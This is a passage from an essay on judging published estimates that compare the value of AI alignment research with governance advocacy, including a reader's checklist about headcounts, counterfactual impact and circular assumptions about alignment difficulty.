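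The essay makes a plausible case that governance would benefit from more advocates and fewer researchers, if advocacy is at least as tractable as the essay assumes. It doesn't show that the student should choose advocacy over alignment research, or claim that research should stop. Some of the research it recommends is technical, such as experiments that show policymakers how a misaligned model behaves.

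### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to any published estimate of this kind:

- Does the figure describe one more person, a stated sum of money, or the success of a whole field or policy? If it describes a whole field or policy, what would one more person change?
- Does the headcount cover the same work, and the same countries, as the benefit?
- Did the author estimate the chance of success for the same worlds as the risk?
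- Does the result apply to an average newcomer or to a fully relevant one, and which is the reader?
- What is the alternative? Would any large number in the estimate, such as the value of the long-term future, apply equally to it?
- If the figures come from a survey, what did respondents think they were being asked?
- Do any of the supporting sources rely on one another?

An estimate may do little more than restate its author's view of alignment difficulty if it combines a large risk with a small headcount and the author never says what extra effort would achieve. Another sign is a headcount that leaves out everyone whose approach the author doubts but counts the newcomer in full. A third is that the author reaches the same conclusion, with the same confidence, whether alignment is easy or hard. This can be justified only if the author gives a separate reason for each case and says how much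 the work would achieve in each.

The student can test an estimate by replacing its assumption about alignment difficulty with that of someone who disagrees, then changing the risk, tractability and relevance weights to match. If the ranking of alignment and governance reverses, it depended on the original assumption, and she should give the ranking no more weight than she gives that assumption. She also shouldn't use the ranking as new evidence that alignment is hard or easy, since difficulty was an input to the estimate.
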